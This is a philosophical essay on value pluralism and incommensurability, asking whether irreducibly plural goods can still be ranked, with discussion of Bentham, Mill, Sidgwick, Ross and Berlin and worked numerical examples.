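# Plural goods and incommensurability: whether irreducible goods can still be ranked

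## What it means for goods to be plural, measurable and rankable

Friendship, knowledge and pleasure all seem worth having for their own sake. Value theory, the philosophical study of what is good and why, offers two accounts of such goods. *Value monism* holds that there is one fundamental value, for example pleasure, from which everything else gets its worth. *Value pluralism* holds that there are several fundamental values, none of which reduces to another or to some further value. According to Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), one value reduces to another when having the first simply consists in having the second. Beauty would reduce to pleasure, for example, if a painting's beauty were nothing more than the pleasure it gives viewers.

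Philosophers on both sides have drawn a conclusion about choice from pluralism. In steps, it runs:

1. Goods are irreducibly plural.
2. So they have no common unit.
3. So nobody can rank them.
4. So there is no "greatest good" to maximize.

Each "so" is a separate claim, and a reader can accept the line above it and reject the line below. These claims matter to how we deliberate. Henry Richardson writes in *Value incommensurability* (1994) that, at first sight, we should maximize if values share a measure, and rational deliberation often seems impossible if they do not.

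Miles Tucker, in *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*, comes close to defending the whole chain. Tucker argues that if two kinds of goodness are really distinct, a scale for both would have to measure two different qualities at once, which is impossible, and that without such a scale the instruction to maximize the good is incoherent. Tucker takes this to count against pluralism, not against maximizing. Chang reports in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection that John Finnis, David Wiggins and Michael Stocker instead reject maximization directly because there is no common unit. Their argument can skip the step about ranking only if "greatest" means the largest measured amount, rather than just the highest rank.

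Bernard Williams, himself a pluralist, rejected the assumption that people can weigh two considerations only by comparing each with a third, common one. He called it "at once very powerful and utterly baseless".

### Plural values and plural bearers

A *bearer of value* is a thing, life, action or outcome that has value, as distinct from the value it has. Every theory allows for many bearers, so believing that many things are good does not make someone a pluralist. Tucker remarks that even a pessimist must admit that more than one life is good.

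Elinor Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), therefore separates two levels. Foundational pluralism puts several values at the most basic level. Non-foundational pluralism finds several values at the level of everyday choice, but explains them all by their contribution to one deeper value. On a view of the second sort, painting a picture produces some amount of beauty, reading a book produces some amount of knowledge, and beauty and knowledge in turn produce amounts of a single thing, say well-being. Whoever holds it can talk about beauty and knowledge all day and remain a monist. (The monist does have to show that the single thing is single. "Well-being" may be only a name for a group that includes pleasure, health and a sense of achievement.)

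G. E. Moore is hard to classify as a monist or a pluralist. He thought that many different sorts of thing are good, and that all of them have one property, goodness, in varying degrees. Mason classes him as a monist at the foundational level. Tucker calls him a "weak pluralist" because Moore needs more than one property (being an instance of pleasure, being an instance of beauty) to explain why things are good, and reserves "strong pluralism" for the view that there are several kinds of goodness. If "goods are plural" means only what Moore accepted, the inference fails at its first step, since his different goods still have amounts of one thing to add up. The inference therefore requires pluralism about value itself, which is what "pluralism" means from here on.

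### Units and rankings

A *cardinal scale* gives the distance between two things as well as their order. Some cardinal scales, such as a yardstick, have a true zero, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. Others, such as the Fahrenheit thermometer, give only intervals, so 20 degrees is ten degrees hotter than 10 but not twice as hot. An ordinal ranking gives first, second and third, but not the distances between them.

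Two goods are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures both. Chang distinguishes the claim that no single unit measures all goods from the stronger claim that no unit measures even a given pair. Two things are *incomparable* if no positive relation of value holds between them: neither is better, they are not equally good, and no further relation holds. Chang has proposed one further relation, which she calls parity. She also insists that every comparison is made in some respect, which she calls the "covering value". One stick can be greater than another in length or in mass, but never just greater.

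The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry, and the usual example is the side and the diagonal of a square. No unit, however small, goes a whole number of times into both. Yet the diagonal is longer than the side, so lengths with no common unit can still be ranked. Aristotle later applied the term to goods, some of which he thought too different for a single unit such as money to measure, though he allowed that money might do for practical purposes.

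The side and diagonal of a square show that we can know an order without having a unit. They don't show that the two lengths lack a common measure, as people sometimes expect them to, because real numbers put 1 and √2 on one scale. The Greeks merely lacked those numbers. For goods, Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* gives the example of choosing between spending a bonus on a new car and giving the money to Oxfam. The gift may be morally better even if there is no unit for measuring how much better. A monist could answer that this unit also exists but hasn't been discovered. Even so, the ranking alone wouldn't imply a unit, because the same order is consistent with any distances between the items, or with no measurable distances at all.

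Things that are incomparable, however, are also incommensurable. If a single scale gave each of two things a number, either one number would be larger or the two would be equal, so the things would be comparable.

Richardson's terms help to show how goods might be ranked without a common unit. *Strong commensurability* is the thesis that one common value ranks the options in every conflict of values. *Weak commensurability* is the thesis that in each conflict some value ranks the options, possibly a different value each time. The 2021 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) notes that someone who denies the strong thesis can still hold the weak one. But the weak thesis does not guarantee a greatest good, because the rankings can form a cycle. Friendship might rank a first option above a second, knowledge the second above a third, and pleasure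 the third above the first.

### One word, several meanings

Some writers use "incommensurable" where this report uses "incomparable". Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. That matches this report's definition of "incomparable" unless there is a fourth relation such as parity. Similarly, when the new natural law theorists Germain Grisez, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle call the basic goods incommensurable, they mean that none is objectively better than another. They define a *basic good* as an irreducible component of human flourishing that gives a reason for action by itself. Chang lists Finnis among the writers who mean the lack of a common unit, which suggests that the two senses are easy to confuse.

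The 2021 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values* encouraged readers to reserve "incommensurable" for values that lack a common cardinal scale. In the June 2025 revision, Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh instead use the word for cases where neither thing is better and they are not equally good. They regret that this leaves no separate term for things that can be ranked without a measure of how much better one is than another, and they set that possibility aside because it has received less attention. But if goods can be ranked this way, the lack of a common unit does not show that they cannot be ranked.

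Loose usage can make the inference from "plural" to "unrankable" look stronger than it is. Stocker has written that by "plural values" he means much the same as "incommensurable values", which makes the step from plurality to the lack of a common unit true by definition. Tucker assumes that incommensurability and incomparability always occur together, and says that defending the assumption would lead too far afield. Anyone who follows both writers concludes that plural goods are unrankable but has not argued for either step.

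### Two goods and three options

Suppose three options differ only in how much friendship and knowledge they bring, each scored from 1 to 3. Option A scores 3 for friendship and 1 for knowledge, written (3,1). Option B is (1,3), and option A-plus, which has a little more knowledge than A, is (3,2). One option *dominates* another when it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

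| Rule | Result | Kind of ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scores with equal weight | A-plus 5; A and B 4 each | Complete, with amounts |
| Put friendship first, with knowledge to break ties | A-plus, then A, then B | Complete, order only |
| Use dominance alone | A-plus above A; B unranked against both | Partial |

In a *complete ranking*, for any two options, one is better or they are equally good. A *partial ranking* orders some pairs and leaves others unranked. Every row of the table has the same two equally irreducible goods, so a pluralist may accept any of the three rows. Andersson and Hsieh also grant that pluralism alone does not entail incommensurability, even in their sense of the word. They add that monism may not rule it out, since a single value could have both qualitative and quantitative aspects, as pleasure does on some readings of John Stuart Mill, and some things that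 have that value might then be unranked.

The goods can also be weighted unequally. Let a point of knowledge count for *w* points of friendship, so that A scores 3 + *w*, B scores 1 + 3*w*, and A-plus scores 3 + 2*w*. A outscores B if *w* is below 1, but B outscores A if *w* is above 1, and A-plus as well if *w* is above 2. Only the ranking of A-plus above A holds at every positive weight, so it is the only one that dominance supports.

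Tucker objects to adding the scores at all. We can add a person's temperature in Fahrenheit to their IQ, but the total measures neither heat nor intelligence, and he thinks the sum of two kinds of goodness is likewise not a scale of value. This is a fair objection to anyone who has no reason for their weights, because the ranking depends on how the scores are spaced. If the three knowledge scores keep their order but become 1, 2 and 9 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the sums become 4 for A, 10 for B and 5 for A-plus, and B moves from joint last to first. The other two rows of the table do not change, because they use only the order within each good. Dominance in particular avoids Tucker's objection, because it compares knowledge with knowledge and friendship with friendship and never trades one for the other.

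The dominance row also follows the pattern of what Chang calls the small improvement argument. Neither A nor B is better. If they were equally good, then A-plus, which is better than A, would have to be better than B. It is not, so A and B are not equally good. In Raz's version, a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. The argument depends on the judgment that the improved option is not better. Critics reply that we may not know the ranking, or that "better" is vague in such cases, as "bald" is. Under equal weights the judgment would be false, because A and B tie at 4 and the extra point of knowledge raises A-plus above B.

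A partial ranking can still have a best option. If we add a fourth option at (3,3), it dominates the other three, even though B remains unranked against A and A-plus. With only the original three there is no best option, but dominance still rules out A. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes optimizing, which is choosing an option at least as good as every alternative, from maximizing, which is choosing one that is not worse than any alternative. Of the original three, choosing B or A-plus would count as maximizing but not as optimizing. Sen's "maximizing" is weaker than the pursuit of a greatest amount, which is what critics of maximization usually have in mind.

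Choices under risk require more than a ranking. Knowing that A-plus is better than A, and A better than B, does not settle whether A for certain is better than an even chance of A-plus or B, because that depends on how far apart the three are in value. Chang therefore concedes that the lack of a common unit undermines expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, which presupposes a cardinal measure of the options.

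Even dominance is disputed. Chang has argued that adding pleasure to a life while changing nothing else may not improve it, because the pleasure is then out of balance. Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz reply that balance is then another dimension of value, and that the life has become worse in that dimension. If they are right, dominance holds, but describing the options takes more than two scores.

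The scores assume that each good can be measured on its own. Writing A-plus as (3,2) and A as (3,1) assumes that amounts of knowledge can be ordered without considering friendship, and adding the scores also assumes that the steps between them are equal. If Finnis is right that even the instances of a single good have no common measure, the scores cannot be added, and options cannot be ranked by dominance either unless those instances can still be ordered without such a measure.

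## Bentham to Ross: the argument that only a single good makes aggregation possible

The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick held that happiness, which they understood as pleasure and the absence of pain, is the one ultimate good. Mill and Sidgwick argued that we need a single good because otherwise nobody could settle how much of one thing to give up for another. If they are right, pluralism rules out *aggregation*, which means combining the goods in an option, or in many people's lives, into one total.

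Their case contains two independent claims. The *sufficiency* claim is that if there is only one good, there is a complete ranking of options. The *necessity* claim is that there is no ranking unless there is only one good. Suppose someone stops treating friendship and knowledge as separate goods in order to get a ranking. They may still not get one if the sufficiency claim is false, and if the necessity claim is false, they didn't need to give up the distinction to get one.

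### Bentham's calculus

Bentham sets out the procedure in the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). For one person, the value of a single pleasure depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time ("propinquity"). To judge an act, Bentham adds its fecundity (the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow) and its purity (the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not). When an act affects several people, he also adds its extent (the number of people affected).

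The last three are easy to handle. Bentham starts with one person, lists the pleasures and pains that the act produces at first, then lists the later ones, and subtracts the pains from the pleasures. Listing the later ones accounts for fecundity and purity. He then does the same for everyone else affected and adds the results. If an act gives one person a pleasure worth 12 and later a pain worth 4, and gives someone else a pain worth 5, the balances are +8 and −5, and the act's general tendency is good by 3.

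Bentham did not expect anyone to go through all this before every moral judgment or law, but he thought people already reason this way when their interests are clear to them. His example is the price of an estate, which depends on how long the buyer will have it, how certain the buyer is to get it, and how soon. But he adds that nobody pricing an estate thinks about the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, since that depends on what each owner does with it. So his evidence from ordinary life covers duration, certainty and nearness but not intensity, which is the hardest of the four to combine with the others.

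### Whether one good guarantees a ranking

Suppose one pleasure has intensity 4 and lasts three hours, and another has intensity 2 and lasts five hours. Bentham's chapter has no rule for combining intensity with duration, and the ranking of the two pleasures depends on that rule.

| Rule | Intensity 4 for 3 hours | Intensity 2 for 5 hours | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply intensity by duration | 12 | 10 | The shorter pleasure |
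| Add intensity and duration | 7 | 7 | Neither; they tie |
| Multiply the square root of intensity by duration | 6 | About 7.1 | The longer pleasure |

We can dismiss addition, because the result would change if we counted time in minutes instead of hours. The square-root rule is harder to dismiss, because it would be correct if a pleasure that people rate as twice as intense gave them less than twice as much pleasure per hour.

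More generally, let an hour of the stronger pleasure be worth *k* hours of the weaker one. Three hours of the stronger are then worth 3*k* hours of the weaker, so they are better than five hours of the weaker if *k* is more than 5/3 and worse if *k* is less. The number *k* is an exchange rate, and we need it even though pleasure is the only good in the example. Sidgwick describes the same trade in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). If one pleasure is more intense than another in a definite ratio, prolonging the weaker one will eventually make the two equal in amount. If *k* is 2, six hours of the weaker pleasure equal three hours of the stronger.

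A hedonist can reply that weighing intensity against duration is not an exchange between different goods. Water that runs at 4 litres an hour for three hours comes to 12 litres, and the rate and time together determine that single quantity. If intensity is the amount of pleasure per hour, multiplying it by duration is likewise the right rule. The reply works only if pleasures have definite amounts per hour, which doesn't follow from pleasure being the only good. Sidgwick lists this as a separate premise. He calls the commensurability of pleasures and pains the "first and most fundamental assumption" of hedonism, because things without determinate quantitative relations cannot be parts of a total.

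A pleasure exists only while someone feels it, and we mostly compare pleasures in imagination rather than side by side. Sidgwick therefore concedes that the definite degree of each pleasure "must remain an *a priori* assumption", though one that reflection suggests and experience does not contradict. The degrees are also hard to estimate, because our moods incline us toward some pleasures and against others. He proposes comparing pleasures at different times and in different moods and averaging the estimates, which he expects to give only a rough approximation.

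Pain raises the same difficulty. Sidgwick counts it as negative pleasure, measured down from a neutral feeling he calls the "hedonistic zero". Suppose an act brings a pleasure of 12 and a pain of 10. If one unit of pain cancels one unit of pleasure, the balance is +2, but if pain counts 1.5 times as much, the balance is −3 and the act is bad. A hedonist can define a unit of pain as the amount that cancels a unit of pleasure, but someone must then judge how many of these units a toothache contains, and the calculus was meant to supply that judgment. Elinor Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites Shelly Kagan's point that we need an account of ill-being as well as of well-being, and takes it as a reason for hedonistic utilitarians to be pluralists.

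Hedonists also disagree about time. Bentham thought nearness makes a pleasure more valuable. Sidgwick thought it rational to care equally about all parts of one's conscious life, as Anthony Skelton notes in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good* (2024). Given a choice between a pleasure of 10 today and one of 12 next year, a hedonist who follows Sidgwick waits. A hedonist who discounts next year's pleasures by a quarter counts the later one as 9 and takes the pleasure today, even though the two agree about what is good.

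These cases show that a hedonist must choose among several rankings, and that the claim that pleasure is the only good does not determine which one to choose.

### Higher pleasures and differences of quality

Mill also complicated the calculus by holding that intellectual pleasures are more valuable than any quantity of bodily pleasure. This is incompatible with adding hours. If an hour of bodily pleasure is worth 1 and an hour of intellectual pleasure is worth 50, then 51 hours of bodily pleasure are worth more than one hour of intellectual pleasure. Replacing 50 with any other finite number only changes how many hours of bodily pleasure are needed.

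We can still rank options by comparing their higher pleasures first and using the lower ones to break ties, just as we did for two separate goods with the rule "friendship first, with knowledge to break ties". Sidgwick had no objection to this in principle. He wrote that if the smallest amount of one kind of pleasure outweighed the greatest amount of another, the calculation would become simpler, because we could treat the lesser kind as practically non-existent. But he thought that in ordinary prudence people assume all pleasures and pains stand in finite ratios to one another.

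Whether higher and lower pleasures are one good or two depends on how we read Mill's test. Mill says the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer. Mason points out that their preferences might merely be evidence of which pleasure is higher, in which case there are at least two irreducible goods. Alternatively, the preferences might be what makes it higher, in which case the one value is being preferred by experienced judges. This monist reading has a gap, because Mill's test does not rank the opera and the novel if half the judges prefer each.

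Amartya Sen proposed reading Mill as a pluralist with what he called a "vector view of utility", in which an experience's utility is an ordered list of numbers instead of a single total. An experience might have a utility of (3,1), with 3 for intellectual and 1 for bodily pleasure. Dominance then ranks some experiences and leaves others unranked, as it did with friendship and knowledge. Sen extended the idea to the view that well-being is the satisfaction of desires, since desires may also differ in kind.

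Sen's view shows that a utilitarian can be a pluralist, but it may not refute the sufficiency claim. If the two entries in the list are separate values, then the unranked pairs result from having two goods, as a monist would expect. Refuting the claim requires a single value whose instances still cannot be ranked.

Chang gives two reasons why monism does not rule out incomparability, although she thinks no two bearers of value are in fact incomparable. First, a single value can vary in quality. Lying in the sun is a lazy pleasure and hearing long-awaited good news is a sharp one, and differences like this could in principle make two instances of one value incomparable. Second, more of a value isn't always better, even with respect to that value. A person can be too friendly to be a good friend, for example. So being able to compare the amounts of a value in two things doesn't guarantee that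 we can compare the things with respect to that value. Chang makes an exception for values that are simply quantities, such as the number of lives saved.

A hedonist will say that pleasure is another exception, and that more of it is always better as far as pleasure goes. If so, Chang's point about friendliness does not apply to pleasure. Her example of sunshine and good news still applies, unless the two experiences are valuable because of what they have in common.

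### Whether pleasure is one thing

Someone lying in the sun and someone opening an acceptance letter do not seem to share any particular sensation. If "pleasure" is only a name for a group of different experiences, hedonism is a form of pluralism that uses one word for several goods.

Some hedonists answer that pleasures do share a feeling. Roger Crisp, in his 2006 book *Reasons and the Good*, treats enjoyment as a general feeling that takes specific forms, as red and blue are specific forms of colour. Ben Bramble's 2013 article *The Distinctive Feeling Theory of Pleasure* adds that we have trouble finding this feeling because it can pervade an experience in amounts too small and scattered for us to notice separately. W. D. Ross, a pluralist, said little about the nature of pleasure, but Skelton takes him to have also assumed a common feeling tone.

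Fred Feldman, in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), holds instead that pleasures have an attitude in common. The sunbather and the successful applicant are each pleased about something, however different their experiences feel. Sidgwick also avoids the search for a common sensation. He defines pleasure as feeling that a person, at the time of feeling it, apprehends as desirable, considered merely as feeling and apart from its causes and consequences. This definition lets him include every kind of delight, enjoyment and satisfaction.

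Both answers may show that pleasure is one thing, but ranking also requires that it come in amounts. In Crisp's comparison, red and blue are both colours, but that doesn't make either more of a colour than the other. Crisp needs the general feeling to have degrees as well as forms, and those degrees must be comparable across forms. Feldman likewise needs the strength of one person's pleasure in the sun to be on the same scale as the strength of another's pleasure in the news. Both can reasonably claim that we make such comparisons all the time, but a pluralist can say the same about comparing friendship and knowledge.

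The sufficiency claim is therefore true only with two added premises, that every option contains a definite amount of the single good and that more of it is always better. These premises guarantee a complete ranking because any two amounts are either equal or one is larger.

### Mill's umpire

The best-known argument for necessity is a few lines in the last chapter of Mill's *A System of Logic*. Mill is discussing "arts", his term for bodies of practical rules. Each art has an end, and its rules are based on scientific findings about how to achieve that end. Builders assume that buildings are desirable, and doctors assume that curing disease is. These ends seldom need defending until they compete. If a town can afford either a theatre or a hospital, it can't choose between them using only the builder's first principle or the doctor's. Mill wanted a more general "Art of Life" to put ends in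 order of precedence.

He then argues that such an art can have only one ultimate standard. There must be some standard for judging the goodness of ends, both absolutely and in comparison with each other. If there were several ultimate principles, the same conduct might be right under one and wrong under another. Resolving the conflict would require a more general principle "as umpire between them", so the original principles would not have been ultimate.

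The argument does show that settling every conflict between goods requires some standard, but the standard need not be another good. The rule "friendship first, with knowledge to break ties" settles every conflict between the two, and so does the rule that a point of knowledge counts for two points of friendship. Neither rule makes friendship and knowledge into forms of a third thing. Mill could answer that the rule is then the one ultimate principle. His conclusion would then be compatible with plural goods, and he has given no argument that the standard must be happiness.

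Mill saw this alternative. He says that writers who did without a universal standard had to suppose that a moral sense tells us both which principles to follow and how to rank them. Instead of refuting them, he says that a book on logic is not the place to discuss the foundations of morality, and that a moral sense would in any case cover only the moral part of conduct. Prudence and taste would still need a standard, and he expects that standard to serve for morality too. He "merely" declares his conviction that happiness is the right standard.

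In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams attacked the assumption behind the umpire. He observed that people weigh aesthetic considerations against economic ones without treating beauty as a kind of economic benefit or treating both as examples of some third kind of consideration. A town council does this when it pays extra for a handsome bridge. Williams's example shows that we do weigh things without appealing to a common consideration, but Mill asked what justifies the result. Mill writes that a speaker's approval is not a sufficient reason for other people to approve, and that it should not be conclusive even for the speaker. If half the council thinks the bridge too expensive, hearing that the other half has weighed the matter will not persuade them.

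This is a serious demand, but monists do not meet it either. When someone asks why happiness should be the standard, Mill offers no further principle, and he couldn't if happiness is ultimate. Justification stops somewhere on either view. A pluralist who can give no further reason for judgments like "this much beauty is worth this much money" leaves more claims without further justification than Mill does, which makes the view less simple. It doesn't follow that the judgments are false or that there is no ranking.

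On the pluralist reading, Mill's higher pleasures count against his own argument. If intellectual and bodily pleasures are irreducibly different goods, then Mill ranks two ultimate goods by asking judges who have tried both, without measuring any third good.

### Sidgwick's search for a system

Sidgwick considers the opposing view more fully. He notes that some people think truth, beauty, freedom and virtue are good in themselves, besides happiness. He describes a man who prefers knowing a painful truth to half-believing a comfortable fiction. If the man later found out that the "truth" was false, he would think his preference had been a mistake, although his experience would have been the same. So he wanted a relation between his mind and the facts rather than a more pleasant state of mind. Sidgwick grants that one could count such relations as part of the good.

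Sidgwick nevertheless rejects the view. When he reflects calmly on these objects, he finds that he can justify the importance people give them only by their contribution to the happiness of sentient beings. Common opinion also seems to him to praise the ideal goods roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. People are most impressed by knowledge when it proves useful. When they seriously dispute whether a line of research is legitimate, as they were then disputing vivisection, both sides argue about its effects on welfare. And when devotion to virtue becomes fanatical and makes people miserable, we decide how far to encourage it by considering its effects on happiness.

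He admits that the appeal to common opinion cannot be fully convincing, since "several cultivated persons" do value knowledge and art for their own sake. Even if praise for these goods were exactly proportional to the pleasure they give, that would not show that pleasure is the source of their value, because people may take pleasure in knowledge because they think it valuable.

Sidgwick's last argument does not depend on his intuitions. Someone who rejects happiness as the common end must still decide whether to pursue truth rather than beauty, or freedom rather than either, and how far to go when the pursuit will cause pain. They therefore need principles for comparing the ideal goods with each other and, unless they think happiness is worth nothing, with happiness. Sidgwick wrote that he had "failed to find" any systematic set of such principles worth serious consideration, and was unable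 to construct one, so he concluded in favor of utilitarianism.

This argument challenges pluralists but does not prove that they must fail. A pluralist who says only that truth and beauty both matter has not told anyone how much suffering a scientific discovery is worth, and Sidgwick is right to press for an answer. But he accepts averages of biased and imagined comparisons as good enough for pleasure, so he cannot reject a ranking of truth and happiness merely because it is rough. He could reply that rough estimates of pleasure at least approach a definite fact, but he described the existence of that fact as an assumption nobody can verify.

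### Moore, Rashdall and Ross

Within a few decades, several philosophers had offered the kind of answer Sidgwick could not find. G. E. Moore thought many things were good and compared them by how much goodness each has, but he denied that the goodness of a whole is always the sum of the goodness of its parts. As Mason explains, a component's contribution to what Moore called an organic unity depends on what it is combined with, so two things worth 1 each on their own might together be worth 5. Wholes can still be ranked in this case, but not by Bentham's method of listing the items separately and summing them.

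Hastings Rashdall went further and called a chapter of *The Theory of Good and Evil* (1907) "The Commensurability of All Values". He counted virtue, intellectual and aesthetic culture, and pleasure among the goods, and did not think they were all forms of pleasure. By calling them commensurable he chiefly meant that we can compare their worth when we have to choose between them. Moore and Rashdall both thought we should produce as much good as possible, so neither saw a conflict between having several goods and maximizing.

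They refute Sidgwick's suggestion that only happiness could make aggregation possible. They less clearly refute Mill, because if every good thing has some amount of one property, goodness, then that property can be the umpire. Someone who thinks ranking requires a single good can fall back on the claim that it requires a single kind of goodness, even if many kinds of thing have it. Donald Regan has defended a position of this sort in recent decades.

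Ross's ranking was more definite. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed four things as good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and justice, by which he meant happiness in proportion to merit. He ranked virtue highest. He thought it likely that "no amount of pleasure is equal to *any* amount of virtue" (quoted in Skelton), and that virtue begins higher on the scale of value than pleasure ever reaches. He also wrote that no gain in pleasure can make up for a loss in virtue.

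These are different claims, as a numerical example shows. Suppose that additional pleasure adds less and less value, so that its total approaches 10 but never reaches it, and that the smallest amount of virtue is worth 10. Any amount of virtue is then worth more than any amount of pleasure, and both are on one cardinal scale. But compare a life with virtue worth 12 and no pleasure to a life with virtue worth 11 and pleasure worth 9. If we add the values, the second life is better by 20 to 12, because the gain in pleasure more than makes up for the loss in virtue. To rule that out, Ross must compare virtue first and consider pleasure only when the lives are equal in virtue. Skelton accordingly describes the two goods as comparable but not commensurable.

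Most critics find this ranking hard to believe. A small loss of virtue seems worth accepting to prevent a great deal of suffering. One of Ross's arguments for the ranking is that getting pleasure for ourselves rarely seems to be a duty, while becoming morally better often does. Skelton replies that even if we have no duty to pursue our own pleasure, it does not follow that virtue is infinitely better than pleasure. The ranking is even harder to believe when outcomes are uncertain. If we multiply the value of each good by its probability, as Bentham's factor of certainty suggests, then a one-in-a-million chance of slightly improving someone's character outweighs the certain relief of any amount of pain.

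A coherent ranking of plural goods, even an implausible one, is enough to refute the claim that they *cannot* be ranked. It doesn't show that they have a ranking we should accept. To show that, pluralists probably need to let a large enough amount of one good outweigh a small amount of another, and to answer Sidgwick, they must then explain how much is enough. Ross's theory of duty offers a model, since it gives no duty absolute priority. A promise to attend a meeting normally binds us, for example, but helping the victims of an accident outweighs it. He thought we can be certain of the basic duties but have only probable opinions about which is weightier in a given case.

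Ross later changed his mind about the scale. In *The Foundations of Ethics* (1939) he distinguished things that are good because they deserve admiration, such as virtue, from things that are good because they are worth taking satisfaction in, such as other people's innocent pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ross, this distinction let him maintain that pleasure is good in itself and that virtue is always greater. This is a harder case for the defender of necessity, because Ross now ranks two different kinds of goodness. His own position also becomes harder to defend. If virtue and pleasure are good in different senses, he has to explain in what respect virtue is greater, and Tucker's objection to putting two kinds of goodness on one scale applies to him in a way that it did not in 1930.

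Ross recognized several goods but kept the idea of the most good. He wrote in *The Right and the Good* that where no promise, debt of gratitude or other special obligation applies, "we ought to do what will produce most good". Because he ranked virtue above pleasure, "most" here can mean the highest-ranked option, but it cannot always mean the largest sum.

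## Berlin: values that conflict and have no common scale (1958 to 1994)

Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), a historian of ideas at Oxford, rejected the kind of fixed order that Ross proposed for virtue and pleasure. He thought no single scale covers everything people rightly care about. Some readers, especially the political philosopher John Gray, think he also held that conflicting values often cannot be compared at all. On their reading, Berlin thought some plural goods cannot be ranked, but he may have denied only that there is a common unit for measuring them.

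Berlin writes near the end of *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), first given as a lecture in 1958, that "human goals are many, not all of them commensurable, and in perpetual rivalry". Some later writers misquote "commensurable" as "comparable", which would mean that some goals cannot be compared. The 1969 text has "commensurable", as does *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, a reprint of the lecture's closing section. In the usual sense of that word, Berlin denies only that all goals can be measured in a common unit.

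One word isn't enough to establish what Berlin meant, however. His editor Henry Hardy, on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's page about the lecture, describes Berlin's later manner as a "rhetorical scatter-gun" rather than a step-by-step exposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin finds "many ambiguities and even obscurities" in his account of pluralism. How he treats values is better evidence of his meaning than his terminology.

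### Four claims about values

Berlin's first claim is that there are several ultimate values and that none is a form of another. If he gave up some of his freedom to make other people less poor or less unequal, he might be right to do so, but he would still have lost freedom. "Everything is what it is," he writes, and liberty is not equality, justice or happiness. A government that censors newspapers to promote equality, and then announces that "social freedom" has increased, has confused equality with freedom.

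He also claims that these values collide. Some collisions depend on circumstances, since a town with more money could have both the theatre and the hospital. Berlin thinks others would remain in any circumstances. "Some among the Great Goods cannot live together," he writes in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), and he calls this a conceptual truth. Justice and mercy, a pair from a 1994 statement of his beliefs quoted in Persuasion, fit this description well. A judge cannot both impose the full punishment an offender deserves and mercifully impose less. Knowledge and happiness, also paired in that statement, are a weaker example because their conflict depends on human psychology. Learning that one has an incurable disease usually makes a person unhappy, but a calmer person might not mind.

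The third claim is that there is no single scale for grading all values. This does not follow from the fact that values conflict. A hedonist who can attend only one of two concerts must give up one pleasure for the other, even though both are on the same scale. Nor must values conflict because they lack a common scale. The pleasure of a walk and the value of a friend's company may have no common unit, but we can have both by walking with the friend.

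Finally, Berlin claims that "every choice may entail an irreparable loss". This could mean that nothing gained ever outweighs what we lose, or only that nothing gained replaces it. The second, weaker reading fits the 1958 lecture, where he writes that a gain in justice, happiness or peace may compensate for a loss of liberty, "but the loss remains". Suppose a point of liberty and a point of justice count equally, and a reform takes a country from 5 points of liberty and 1 of justice to 3 of liberty and 6 of justice. The total rises from 6 to 9, so the reform is an improvement, but the country still has 2 points less liberty. A loss can therefore be irreparable in Berlin's sense even when the options have a complete ranking.

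In both works Berlin mainly attacks the belief in a perfect society, in which people realize all true values together. He blames this belief for mass killing, because people who expect such a society will think any sacrifice for it worthwhile. But a maximizer doesn't have to hold this belief. If we score options from 1 to 3 on liberty and on equality, Berlin is arguing that nobody can have (3,3). It doesn't follow that (3,1), (2,2) and (1,3) are unranked, and a utilitarian who gave up on (3,3) could still look for the best of those three. Of Berlin's four claims, only the denial of a single scale threatens that search.

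### The slide-rule argument

Berlin supports this denial by arguing that if all values could be graded on one scale, finding the highest would be "a mere matter of inspection", and moral decision would be an operation that "a slide rule could, in principle, perform". He thinks assuming such a scale would falsify our knowledge that we are free agents.

Sidgwick is a counterexample to the first step, since he put all pleasures on one scale and still expected only rough estimates of them. Things can have a definite order that nobody is able to determine, as objects had an order by temperature before there were thermometers.

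It is also doubtful that being able to calculate the right choice would make us less free. A shopper who knows that one of two identical loaves is cheaper can still buy the more expensive one. Perhaps Berlin means that we would have nothing left to decide, because the answer would exist before we chose. But an answer also exists in advance whenever one option is plainly better, and we do not usually feel less free then. For his argument to work, he would need to show that serious moral choices have no answer in advance, which anyone who believes in a complete ranking denies.

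If the argument did work, it would rule out more than a common unit. The rule "friendship first, with knowledge to break ties" uses no units, so a slide rule couldn't apply it, but a clerk could apply it just as mechanically. Berlin seems to object to any general procedure for making moral decisions, whether or not it uses a cardinal scale.

He also appeals to experience, in which he says we face choices "between ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute". Two ends are equally ultimate if neither gets its value from the other. They can be equally ultimate without mattering equally, just as two people can be equally adult without being the same age. If they did matter equally, they would be comparable.

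### Where Berlin compares values

In the 1958 lecture, Berlin repeatedly compares liberty with other things. He says we justify compulsory schooling and the ban on public executions by judging that ignorance and cruel pleasures are "worse for us than the amount of restraint needed to repress them". He writes that an Egyptian peasant needs clothes or medicine more than personal liberty, and that we must weigh the extent of anyone's liberty against equality, justice, happiness, security and public order. Someone who thought liberty and education incomparable could not say that ignorance is worse than compulsory schooling.

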